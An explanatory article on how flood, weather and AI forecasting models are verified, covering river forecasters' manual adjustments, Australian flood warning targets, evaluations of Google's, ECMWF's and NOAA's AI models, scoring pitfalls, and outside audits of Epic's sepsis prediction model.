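River forecasters make adjustments before each model run as well as editing the finished forecast. They compare the model's recent river levels with gauge readings and, where the two disagree, change the rainfall data, the model's internal state or its output until the model behaves as they expect. On a day with many floods, checking the rainfall data alone can take six hours.

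Suppose the model puts the river at 2 meters and the gauge shows 2.6. The forecaster could add 0.6 meters to the output, or decide that the soil is wetter than the model assumes and raise the soil moisture. Both changes make the output match the gauge now, but they give different forecasts if 2 inches of rain fall tomorrow. With the old soil moisture, say 30% of the rain runs off, or 0.6 inches. With the wetter soil, it might be 50%, or 1 inch. At the Arkansas-Red Basin center's example gauge, an inch of runoff adds 5,700 cubic feet per second after 24 hours, so the rain would add 3,420 with the old soil moisture and 5,700 with the wetter soil.

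When a forecaster makes the soil in a river model wetter, the next day's run starts from that soil. Even if nobody adjusts that run, it still reflects the forecaster's earlier judgment. A weather service can compare a forecaster with unadjusted model guidance, but a river center has no such guidance unless it runs a second copy of the model that forecasters never adjust.

The adjustments also make old forecasts hard to reproduce. To test whether a new model would have done better in a past flood, a hydrologist can run it on the old rainfall, but the old adjustments won't fit if the new model has different soil layers. Without adjustments, the test compares the new model alone with the old model plus an experienced forecaster. *Challenges of operational river forecasting* (Pagano, Wood and colleagues, 2014) treats running the service as a separate challenge, alongside data, models and warnings.

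Welles and colleagues recommended keeping control forecasts and rerunning each forecast afterwards with the rain that actually fell. Suppose the forecast peak was 6 meters, the river reached 7, and the rerun gives 6.8. Then 0.8 meters of the error came from the rain forecast and 0.2 from everything else, including the model, the adjustments and the rating curve. A center could also compare adjusted and unadjusted runs this way to learn what its forecasters contribute.

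At the time of the Texas flood, the river center in Fort Worth had filled only one of its four senior hydrologist positions. Its officials told the Office of Inspector General that staffing had been adequate, but they worried about losing experienced people. *Automation and human expertise in operational river forecasting* (2016) draws seven lessons for river services from the automation of weather forecasting.

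### Promises in meters and hours

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Service Level Specification for Flood Forecasting and Warning Services for Victoria* (2026) gives the minimum notice each town can expect. For many places, it also sets a margin, usually 0.3 meters, within which 70% of the Bureau's peak forecasts should fall.

| Forecast location | Minor, moderate and major flood levels (meters) | Minimum notice | Margin for 70% of peaks |
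|---|---|---|---|
| Yarra River at Templestowe | 3.5, 6.0, 8.0 | 6 hours (above 6.0 meters) | 0.3 meters |
| Maribyrnong River at Maribyrnong | 1.7, 2.3, 2.9 | 9 hours | 0.3 meters |
| Ovens River at Wangaratta | 11.9, 12.4, 12.7 | 9 hours | 0.3 meters |
| Docker Road Bridge, Ovens basin | 3.7, 3.95, 4.1 | 6 hours | 0.3 meters |

Residents can understand these targets without knowing statistics, but the same margin matters more in some places than in others. At Templestowe, 0.3 meters is small compared with the two meters between the moderate and major flood levels. At Docker Road Bridge, if the Bureau forecast a peak of 3.85 meters, a minor flood, and the river reached 4.1 meters, a major one, the forecast would still count as accurate.

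The accuracy target also applies to the easier forecast, the predicted peak. The Bureau acknowledges that its peak predictions are generally more accurate than those it issues while a flood is still developing, when it can say only that the river will reach or exceed some level. People need those early predictions to move cattle or cars in time. On some small creeks the minimum notice is "0-3 hrs", which commits the Bureau to almost no warning time.

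Few floods happen at any one place, so the 70% target is hard to check locally. Suppose a town has ten floods in a decade. If the Bureau forecasts 70% of peaks within the margin in the long run, it will still get fewer than seven of the ten right about 35% of the time. If its long-run rate is only 50%, it will get seven or more right about 17% of the time. Pooling results across towns gives a more reliable estimate, but it can hide a town where the forecasts are always bad.

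If a gauge stops sending data, the Bureau may stop forecasting the flood's height at that location and forecast only its class (minor, moderate or major). Many locations with class-only forecasts have no accuracy target, so a broken gauge can remove a target instead of causing the Bureau to miss it. The Bureau does undertake to tell emergency agencies when it expects service to fall below the promised level. It also reports its performance each year to a committee that includes the state emergency service, water authorities and local government, and publishes the report.

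### Flash floods

The Victorian targets leave out flash floods, which the Bureau defines as floods that come less than six hours after the rain. The US National Weather Service does have a target for flash floods, an average of 65 minutes' notice, but the average it achieves depends on which warnings are counted.

For example, the inspectors counted the 26 minutes' notice at Kerrville in the 2025 flood from a flash flood warning at 5:34 a.m. Counting from the earlier river flood warning would give 147 minutes, but they left that warning out because it did not set off phone alerts. Their choice is reasonable for people asleep at home, but it understates the notice available to an emergency manager who was watching the river forecasts.

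Most flash floods happen on creeks and streets with no gauge, so verifying a warning usually depends on reports from police, volunteer spotters and residents. As with Finley's tornadoes, a correct warning counts as a false alarm if nobody reports the flood. Forecasters who call people for reports after issuing a warning will also find more floods inside the warned area than outside it, which makes detection look better than it was.

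AI models trained on such reports can reproduce their gaps. In March 2026 Google began issuing urban flash flood predictions up to 24 hours ahead. The training method uses news data, according to *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026). News reports are a sensible source where no gauges exist, but a city with few reporters will seem to have few floods, both in the training data and in any test that uses the same kind of data.

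### AI flood models on gauged rivers

Google's first global river model became the best-known AI flood system after Grey Nearing and colleagues published their evaluation of it in 2024. The model is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that retains information from past inputs. The evaluation found it more accurate than GloFAS, a global flood forecasting system that ECMWF runs for the European Union. By then, Google was publishing forecasts for more than 80 countries.

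In that evaluation, a hit meant that the model's flow and the observed flow each passed its own threshold within two days of the other. For a ten-year flood, the model's threshold was the flow that the model itself exceeded once in ten years on average. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the model more strictly, requiring both flows to pass the observation-based threshold on the same day. They tested only the model's estimate of the current day's flow, which should be its easiest task.

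| Flood size | Floods caught, original rules | Alarms that were right, original rules | Floods caught, strict rules | Alarms that were right, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50-year | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 100-year | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The original rules can be defended. A model that is always 20% too low may still rank floods correctly, and a user who knows about this bias can act on thresholds taken from the model's own output. Rivers without gauges have no observed thresholds to use. Li and colleagues answer that a developer who claims to warn of real floods should first demonstrate this on rivers with gauges. They also object that the two-day margin can credit an estimate of today's flow with a flood that happened two days earlier.

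Their own rules are too harsh in one respect. The model predicts daily averages, so if a flood arrives just before midnight and the model predicts it for the next day, the forecast can count as both a miss and a false alarm. A one-day margin would have been a useful middle case. But even under the generous original rules, the model missed 86% of the 100-year floods. That estimate is uncertain, because only about 260 of the 5,065 rivers had a flood of that size on record.

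Li and colleagues, two of whom work for provincial flood forecasting services in Canada, call GloFAS a weak baseline because many countries have locally tuned models that often do better. But they did not score any local service by the strict rules, so their results show that the global model is poor at rare floods, but not that a local forecaster would have caught more. The right baseline depends on what people would otherwise have. In Alberta that is the province's forecast, and on many rivers in poorer countries it may be GloFAS or nothing.

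Google has since replaced the model with version 2. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,223 rivers. On gauged rivers, version 2's six-day forecasts were as accurate as version 1's estimates for the current day. On ungauged rivers, the gain was one day. Google's conference abstract, *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources* (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026), instead compares forecasts from both models and reports that the new seven-day forecasts are as accurate as the old five-day ones.

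The six-day gain is measured with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of daily flow, which is higher when a model gets the seasons right. The model does not predict river levels. One referee (EGUsphere, 2026) noted that the paper tests only the core of a flood forecasting system, and asked for scores on individual flood events. Cohen and colleagues list weather data and fixed facts about each basin as inputs, but no current gauge readings. On a large, slow river, a persistence forecast, which assumes the flow won't change, would therefore be hard for the model to beat a day ahead.

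### AI models against official forecasts

Tests against forecasts that a river center actually issued are more useful to an agency deciding which system to run. Tran, Xu and colleagues' *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* compared machine-learned models with the California Nevada River Forecast Center's forecasts at 50 places from 2012 to 2022. The official forecasts were generally better for flow and flood peaks, especially at longer lead times, according to Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting*. The machine-learned models were sometimes more accurate at very short lead times, but their accuracy declined quickly at longer ones. The researchers attribute the official forecasts' advantage to the forecasters' ability to spot model errors and bad input data.

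*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* reports nearly the opposite from a comparison of a machine-learned model with official NWS forecasts. The forecasters did better for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the model did better after that. The results may differ because of the rivers, the models or the rain data. A model given the rain that actually fell has information about the days ahead that no forecaster had at the time, and this advantage grows with lead time. Unless the model and the forecasters use the same rain forecasts, the test doesn't show which would do better in service.

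It is easier to improve on a raw model than on a forecast that people have already corrected. The American Geophysical Union's 2025 article *AI boosts National Weather Model flood prediction accuracy sixfold* describes how researchers, including members of Tran's team, used AI to improve the government's National Water Model. The sixfold gain is over that model, not over the forecasts from river centers, where forecasters already correct their own models by hand. The same researchers found that Google's AI model on its own generally underpredicted flood flows. The article says Google's model leaves out details such as elevation, vegetation and reservoirs, but version 2 includes all three among its 92 fixed facts about each basin.

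ECMWF is building its own AI river model, AIFL. Such models often do worse in service than in tests because they are trained on reconstructions of past weather but then have to work from forecasts. To address this, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) trained AIFL on reconstructed weather first and then adjusted it on real forecasts. Their paper, *AIFL*, reports that the model detected a roughly one-in-20-year flood up to six days ahead. One detected flood doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms, and as of August 2026 AIFL had not yet been systematically compared with GloFAS.

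### Rivers without gauges

AI models hold the most promise on ungauged rivers, where forecasts are hardest to check. Developers simulate an ungauged river by leaving a gauge out of the training data and then testing the model there. This method is sound if rivers without gauges resemble rivers with them, but gauges are common in rich countries and on large rivers, and scarce on small rivers in poor countries. The published improvement can also depend on which rivers count as ungauged. Another referee for EGUsphere (2026) warned that some test rivers may have changed from ungauged to gauged between the two versions of Google's model, which would affect the comparison.

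National services can do part of the checking themselves. Google has released the code for its river model, and Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* says that the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute has tested the framework. An agency can now train the model on its own gauges without sharing its data, then compare the model's accuracy with that of its official forecasts. A service with few gauges could install temporary ones on a sample of rivers for a few wet seasons, though they would still record few large floods.

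There is no agreed way to verify global flood forecasts. The WMO has set up a pilot study of global river flood products, including those of private companies, partly to suggest common verification methods. Results are due in 2026.

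## How do weather services decide whether to trust an AI model?

Weather models, unlike global river models, go through an established routine before a service relies on them. Developers rerun the proposed model on past dates, then run it in real time beside the current one. Evaluators compare the two on a scorecard, a grid of results by variable, region and lead time, and forecasters report what they see on the maps. Managers then decide whether to adopt the model, and scoring continues afterwards.

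In the United States, the National Weather Service's Model Evaluation Group (MEG) evaluates every current and proposed model. Its tasks include looking for systematic changes that the statistics might not reflect (NOAA, 2020). The group also holds webinars to help field offices write formal recommendations on major upgrades.

Reading a scorecard takes judgment because some of the marked differences may be due to chance. A scorecard with five variables, 20 regions and ten lead times has 1,000 cells. If two models are equally good and evaluators mark every difference large enough that chance would produce it only 5% of the time, about 50 cells will be marked, half of them against the new model. A scorecard may also have no separate cell for some places. Masi and Balestriero (2025) point out in *SAFE* that the 17 geographic regions on ECMWF's scorecards leave out large parts of Brazil, eastern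 Africa and Central America.

Developers can rerun a physics model on almost any past year, but reruns are harder to use with an AI model because it may already have learned from that year's weather. ECMWF trained the first operational version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) on data for 1979 to 2022, according to Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*. When it entered service in February 2025, only about two years of weather were left to test it on that it had not been trained on.

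### Two agencies, two launches

| | ECMWF's AIFS | NOAA's AIGFS |
|---|---|---|
| Entered service | February 25, 2025 | December 2025 |
| Origin | ECMWF's own design | Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained further on NOAA and ECMWF data |
| Main result | Errors typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's several days ahead | Generally better than the physics model |
| Hurricanes | Better tracks, winds much too weak | Better tracks at five to six days, somewhat worse wind speeds |
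| Repair | Correction back-tested by August 2026 | New training method in service from July 27, 2026 |

ECMWF had run experimental AI forecasts since October 2023, but Pinnington and colleagues wrote that they could begin to learn from forecasters how the model handled individual events only after its launch. Launching it carried little risk because ECMWF kept its physics model running alongside. In July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble version of the AI model.

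ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee does part of the continued monitoring by reviewing the scores every year. In its October 2025 assessment, printed in Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, the committee welcomed the AI models' lead on many variables and noted that their forecasts changed less from run to run than the physics model's. It also recorded the hurricane problem and a small drop in AIFS's skill over the previous 12 months, which several other AI models shared. The shared drop might only mean that the weather was harder to predict, and comparison with a baseline could help to check this.

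NOAA also knew about a weakness when it launched the systems. Two months earlier, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) had reported the worse wind speed forecasts and announced a fuller review by the Model Evaluation Group. One of the new systems pools 31 simulations from an AI ensemble with 31 from the physics ensemble. It beat both ensembles on the main atmospheric variables, but its forecasts of hurricane wind speed were worse than those of the physics ensemble alone.

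NOAA's accounts of the AI ensemble differ slightly. Wang and colleagues called it comparable to the physics ensemble, while NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports an extra day of skill. The difference may come from the variables or the test period, and outsiders need the scores to find out. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced public pages with those scores on June 17, 2026, six months after the launch.

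The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced a new version of AIGFS at 3:20 p.m. Eastern time on July 27. The new version had taken effect with that day's 1200 UTC (8 a.m. Eastern) run. Anyone who scores AIGFS on the 2026 hurricane season therefore has to split the record at that date, because the two parts come from different versions of the model.

A national service can also add an AI model to its existing system as another input. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology ran forecasts from the AI model AIFS through the statistical program it already uses to correct its physics models. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) reports that the unchanged program improved AIFS about as much as it improved the physics models. When a service blends forecasts from several models, it can give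 a new one a small weight at first and increase that weight as the model builds a record.

### The double penalty

NOAA's July upgrade replaced the error measure that AIGFS was trained to minimize, the mean squared error at each grid point. That measure penalizes a slightly misplaced storm twice, once where the forecast put it and once where it occurred.

Suppose a storm is certain to drop 40 millimeters of rain on one of four neighboring squares, but the data don't show which one.

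| Forecast | Expected squared error, added over the four squares |
|---|---|
| 40 mm in one square, picked at random | 2,400 |
| No rain anywhere | 1,600 |
| 10 mm in every square | 1,200 |

Under squared error, forecasting no storm scores better than forecasting a realistic storm in the wrong place, and forecasting light rain over a wide area scores best. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to spread the rain out, so it never forecasts more than 10 millimeters here, although 40 will certainly fall somewhere. The effect grows with lead time because the storm's position becomes harder to predict.

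Smoothing can also account for part of a model's lead on a scorecard. Take forecast and observed departures from the seasonal average, with a correlation of r. If the observed departures have a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast ones s, then

mean squared error = 1 + s² − 2rs,

which is smallest at s = r. For r = 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather (s = 1) has a root mean squared error of 0.89. Shrinking every departure to 60% of its size lowers that to 0.80, an 11% gain with no new information. The gains ECMWF reports are of about this size, so for a single forecast a user should ask how much of the lead is smoothing. The lead of ECMWF's AI ensemble is harder to explain this way, because it also holds on a proper score, and such a score penalizes an ensemble that is too smooth.

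An ensemble avoids this smearing because each simulation puts the full 40 millimeters in one square, and the square varies between simulations, so each of the four squares has a 25% chance of heavy rain. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe overly smooth fields as typical of the first generation of AI models.

The same issue lies behind a dispute about record-breaking weather. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still ‘outperform AI’ for extreme weather forecasts*, reported a study that found AI models worse than physics models at forecasting records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, objected that such studies mostly compare an AI forecast of the average outcome with a single run of ECMWF's physics model, which is not an average. When a record was broken,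 that single run had forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in over 80% of cases. The same test would therefore favour the single run over the ensemble, and nobody considers that a reason to stop using ensembles.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles with each other instead, using heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every simulation in the physics ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind ensemble, the share was 9% to 17%. The result is strong for heat, but it covers one year and one variable, and temperature varies more smoothly from place to place than hurricane winds do.

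### Good tracks, useless winds

AIFS's hurricane track forecasts were excellent in 2025, but it had essentially no skill at forecasting wind speed. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that it underestimated that season's storm winds by almost 29 knots on average, which is close to the difference between a weak tropical storm and a hurricane.

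The model's grid squares are about 28 kilometers wide, too coarse to capture the core of a hurricane, and training on squared error smoothed the winds further. Its training archive, ERA5, represents storms just as coarsely. Local 10 reported that DeepMind's hurricane model avoids this problem because its developers added the recorded maximum winds of past storms to the training data.

When Storm Ciarán struck Britain and France in November 2023, AI models predicted its path correctly but not its strongest winds, and physics models on grids of similar size did better. Global average scores barely reflect such errors because a storm's core covers a tiny part of the globe.

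ECMWF and the University of Cambridge trained a second, smaller system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict AIFS's errors and subtract them, then tested it on storms from 2025.

| 2025 storms | AIFS | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average wind bias | about −29 knots | about −2 knots |
| Error during rapid intensification | about 70 knots | about 23 knots |

The average error fell by a factor of about three, to 11 knots. That is statistically indistinguishable from the error of DeepMind's model and similar to that of the official US forecasts where the two could be compared. The correction was developed without data from 2025, the only season in the test. It changes only the storm's reported wind and pressure. It does not strengthen the wind field in AIFS, so a program that calculates storm surge from that field would still use winds that are too weak.

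In August 2026 the correction was not yet running in real time and was not yet available for the AIFS ensemble, which professional forecasters use more. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, advised readers to distrust weak hurricanes in that ensemble's forecasts for the rest of the season.

### Testing a model on its own textbook

Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather since 1940, known as a reanalysis. ERA5 blends old observations with a physics model that fills in the gaps, so it contains that model's errors. Testing an AI model against ERA5 as well rewards it for reproducing those errors.

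Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested seven AI models over India. The models' errors were 15 to 45% larger when measured against 458 weather stations than against ERA5. Some of that gap would appear for any model, because a station measures one point and a forecast covers a whole grid square. The rain results are more worrying. The three models tested on rain forecast too much light rain and too little heavy rain compared with Indian gauges, and ERA5 takes in no rainfall measurements from India.

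The choice of dataset used to represent what happened can also change which model scores best. Wessel and colleagues scored two AI ensembles' three-day forecasts of record heat against three such datasets. The table gives the ensembles' skill relative to ECMWF's physics ensemble.

| Record of what happened | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast, operational version |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's operational analysis | 24% | 21% |
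| ERA5 | worse than physics | worse than physics |
| 5,778 weather stations | 10% | 7% |

Both models had received extra training on the operational analysis. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the reverse pattern in a test on 2020, beating the physics ensemble on ERA5 but coming last on the operational analysis. The two archives contain 622,799 and 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022 and share only 317,268. Station observations are the closest thing to a neutral reference, and the AI models were also better when measured against them, but by less than half the margin.

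Overlap between training and test years is a simpler problem but easy to miss. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten AI models on 30 dates from 2021 to 2024 and describes all the dates as later than the models' training data. But its table lists 2022 as the first year after the training data ends for Microsoft's Aurora, whose extra training ran through 2021. The safest test uses forecasts stored before the weather happened.

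### Where the models are worse

Masi and Balestriero scored six AI models' forecasts for 2020 separately for each country. In forecasts twelve hours ahead, four of the six models had their largest errors in low-income countries. In forecasts two or more days ahead, every model's errors increased with national income.

This is weak evidence that the models favor poor countries. Many poor countries are in the tropics, where temperature and pressure change so little from day to day that even a forecast of no change has small errors, and Masi and Balestriero compared raw errors, not skill. They also used ERA5 as the truth. ERA5 relies more on its physics model in places with few observations, so comparing forecasts with it may hide errors where people have the fewest other forecasts.

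Wessel and colleagues measured skill against the physics ensemble. For extreme heat, WeatherNext 2's advantage was over 30% in Asia and smallest in Africa and the southern mid-latitudes. A service in southern Africa therefore can't rely on a global figure and has to score the model against observations from its own stations.

### Standards in the making

More than 200 experts discussed these problems in October 2025 at a workshop hosted by Environment and Climate Change Canada. According to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), the main concern was that developers now use verification scores to train models, so the choice of score shapes the forecast. Some scores make forecasts too smooth and others make them too rainy. Participants in an existing comparison project then planned to test AI and physics models on one shared global dataset, with no overlap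 between training and test data. The tests would cover basic skill, physical consistency and extremes, with extra attention to Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions.

Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, ask whether it is circular to train and judge a model with the same score. The smoothing example suggests that it is, at least for a single forecast scored on squared error. They also warn that most evaluations cover a few years at best, and that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them by choosing favorable variables, periods and scores. They therefore recommend including tests on which AI models do badly. No formula finds those tests, and people usually spot a fault such as rain over a desert by looking at maps.

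ECMWF's Zied Ben Bouallègue offers a way to sort the tests. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, distinguishes three kinds of realism:

- **Functional:** the forecast is close to what happened on the day.
- **Structural:** over many days, forecasts vary as much as the real weather does.
- **Physical:** the forecast is possible under the laws of nature.

The smeared rain forecast does well on the first and fails the second. For the third, Ben Bouallègue uses the philosopher Karl Popper's term "falsification" and proposes rejecting a forecast that conflicts with established physics, even before the outcome is known. One such test is to change the starting conditions very slightly. Small differences grow rapidly in the real atmosphere, but Bröcker and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI forecasts did not reproduce this growth.

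ECMWF added a final layer to AIFS that keeps rain from going below zero and snowfall from exceeding total precipitation. This improved the rain scores and reduced an excess of drizzle. But a physically possible forecast can still be wrong, and the limits remove an easy warning sign, since users who see negative rain know that something is wrong.

### Who checks a company's model?

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) relies on Google DeepMind's hurricane model. According to the company's paper, whose abstract Human Progress reprints in *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, the model had an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025. The NHC could judge the model for itself because it had stored the 2025 forecasts as they arrived and scored them alongside its own.

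That check works without access to the model, but it covers only the version that was running. In September 2025, Google updated the program that locates hurricanes in the model's output, and Local 10 cautions that this may have affected the season's scores for rapid intensification. In 2026, it raised the maximum number of simulations from 50 to 1,000. A service that sees only the output depends on the company to announce such changes. It also can't confirm that a company excluded past storms from the training data before rerunning the model on them.

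Outsiders can do more checking when models are open. ECMWF has released AIFS for anyone to download and run, and NSF Unidata, a US data service for universities, distributes the output of NOAA's AI models. A few former NHC staff, such as James Franklin and Wallace Hogsett, still do much of the outside checking of hurricane forecasts. Hogsett, who led the center's adoption of AI models, founded the company HurriLab in June 2026. HurriLab's analysis of Hurricane Isaias, which Lowry published, put every DeepMind version first, the European and American AI ensembles next and the physics ensembles last. The physics ensembles predicted landfall a day or more late. One storm isn't enough to rank the models. It would also be better if some of the checkers had no past ties to the models or the center.

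The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR) is developing an independent comparison of AI and physics models for users such as insurers and governments. NSF NCAR's *BEACON* contends that no independent benchmark yet shows which models are ready for real decisions. The comparison uses METplus, the verification software that also produces NOAA's public scores. Another project, Extreme Weather Bench, offers a standard set of dangerous events, with observations and scores. Its contributors include scientists from ECMWF and Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, but Brightband, the company behind it, is building its own forecasting system.

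Developers can see any fixed set of past cases and, intentionally or not, tune their models to it, which they can't do when forecasts are scored in real time. Such a benchmark is useful for screening out bad models quickly, but a service should require a season of stored real-time forecasts before it gives a model much weight.

### Is skill enough?

McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* summarizes interviews with 29 National Weather Service forecasters between 2021 and 2023. The researchers found that forecasters come to trust guidance by using it and watching it over time. Some cared less about how developers had built a tool than about how well it verified.

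Forecasters' impressions can mislead too. In a 2024 trial, participants compared week-ahead forecasts from three AI models and the main US physics model. They preferred the physics model on 11 of 20 days, more often than it had the best objective scores, probably because its maps contained more realistic detail.

The case for relying on skill is that forecasters can test a model against thousands of weather outcomes, and that physics models can't be fully explained either, since their developers adjust many settings until the output fits observations. A forecaster who rejects the more accurate forecast because nobody can explain it gives the public a worse one.

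Bröcker and colleagues argue that a physics model comes with guarantees that an AI model lacks. If a physics model creates air from nothing, its developers know that they have made a mistake. An AI model may conserve air in every case anyone has checked and fail in the next. Even if a certain kind of failure has not occurred in two years of daily forecasts, it could still happen as often as one day in 240, or more than once a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. There are far fewer days of dangerous weather to check, so the failure rate on those days is even less certain.

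AI models may also make the same errors. Most of them are trained on ERA5 and start each forecast from ECMWF's analysis, which a physics model helps to produce. An error in that analysis would affect all of them, and their agreement would make the forecast look more certain than it was.

A good record justifies using an AI model for the variables, places and lead times in which it has done well, with a physics model run alongside as a check. It does not yet justify switching the physics model off. ECMWF's developers point to a snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025, an event expected about once a century, which their AI model, AIFS, forecast well four days ahead. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and they chose it. A harder test is to retrain a model without the most extreme events and see whether it can still forecast them. Only someone who can retrain the model can run that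 test, which for a private model usually means the company that owns it.

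## Which of these practices carry over to other AI prediction systems?

A hospital that buys a prediction model is in much the same position as the National Hurricane Center with DeepMind's model. It sees the output, can't retrain the model and has to find out for itself how good the predictions are. Many hospitals skip that last step. The best-documented case is an alert for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a few hours' warning would help a lot. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores every patient for sepsis risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

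### Outside audit

The step to copy is giving the stored predictions and the outcomes to people with no stake in the model. This first happened on a large scale for Epic's sepsis model in 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues scored it at the University of Michigan's hospitals (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

| | Epic's own figures | Michigan audit |
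|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, 2013–15 | 38,455 hospitalizations at one health system, 2018–19 |
| Definition of sepsis | Billing codes | Official surveillance criteria, or billing codes plus clinical signs |
| AUC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations. It caught 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis and missed 1,709. The same number of alerts issued at random would have caught about 463. By the measures weather services use, the model had a probability of detection of 33%, a false alarm ratio of 88% and a critical success index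 of 10%.

Epic replied that the threshold was too low for attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but the model would also miss more cases, and it already missed two thirds of them. Raising the threshold would not change the AUC, which does not depend on it. Under the bell-curve assumptions that Brooks and Correia used for tornado warnings, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to a d′ of 1.35, about what they estimated for tornado forecasters at their best, while an AUC of 0.63 corresponds to a d′ of less than 0.5.

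One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was correct for the company's own definition of sepsis, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Later audits supported Michigan's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and got 0.65.

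Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms and that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. But as of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still running the first version. NOAA could retire the NAM for every office at once, but nobody can do that with a product that each hospital configures for itself.

### Stored predictions and a silent run

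Before showing anyone an alert, an operator can run the model on live cases, save every score with its time and model version, and match the scores to outcomes afterwards. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. For more than five months in 2024, the second version of the model scored patients in 198,494 encounters, and no clinician saw the results. The researchers kept the model unchanged throughout, and weekly checks found no decline in its accuracy. Because the scores were hidden, alerts couldn't change patients' treatment and therefore their outcomes.

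A replaced model is worth keeping too because, like a weather service's old guidance, it is needed to measure progress. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four US health systems that had switched to version 2 of Epic's model and left version 1 running unseen in the background. Across 227,091 encounters, AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time its figures held up.

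| Health system | AUC, version 2 | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital can't adopt another hospital's alert threshold. If Michigan had set its threshold at 35, which suits Cleveland, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

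Storing predictions in advance matters even more for language models, because their training data may include the outcome. Developers sometimes test them on past events and try to hide everything written later. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasting, describes how this can fail if a search engine misdates an article or the developers are wrong about when the model's training data ended.

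### A baseline: what the staff already knew

Climatology is a poor baseline for a hospital's prediction model because doctors are already assessing the patients. A more useful measure is how often the model flags a patient before the staff have acted, so the operator has to record when they first acted. In the Michigan audit, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one useful alert for every 38 hospitalizations it flagged.

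Dutta and colleagues reran their analysis using only the scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, a blood test they use when they suspect sepsis. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. At the four systems in the other study, adjusting for the first test, culture or antibiotic order lowered the AUC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the typical correct alert still came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. The two teams filtered the scores differently, which may explain part of the gap.

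Bedside checklists are another simple baseline. Wong and colleagues write that version 2 outperforms several of them, but they take the checklists' results from other studies. Scoring version 2 and the checklists on the same patients would be a stronger test.

### Like for like

Most of the ways in which a weather score can mislead have a close equivalent in the sepsis studies.

- **Pooling easy and hard cases.** At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and sepsis was very rare among them. Telling these patients from very sick ones is easy. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, against 0.89 for everyone.
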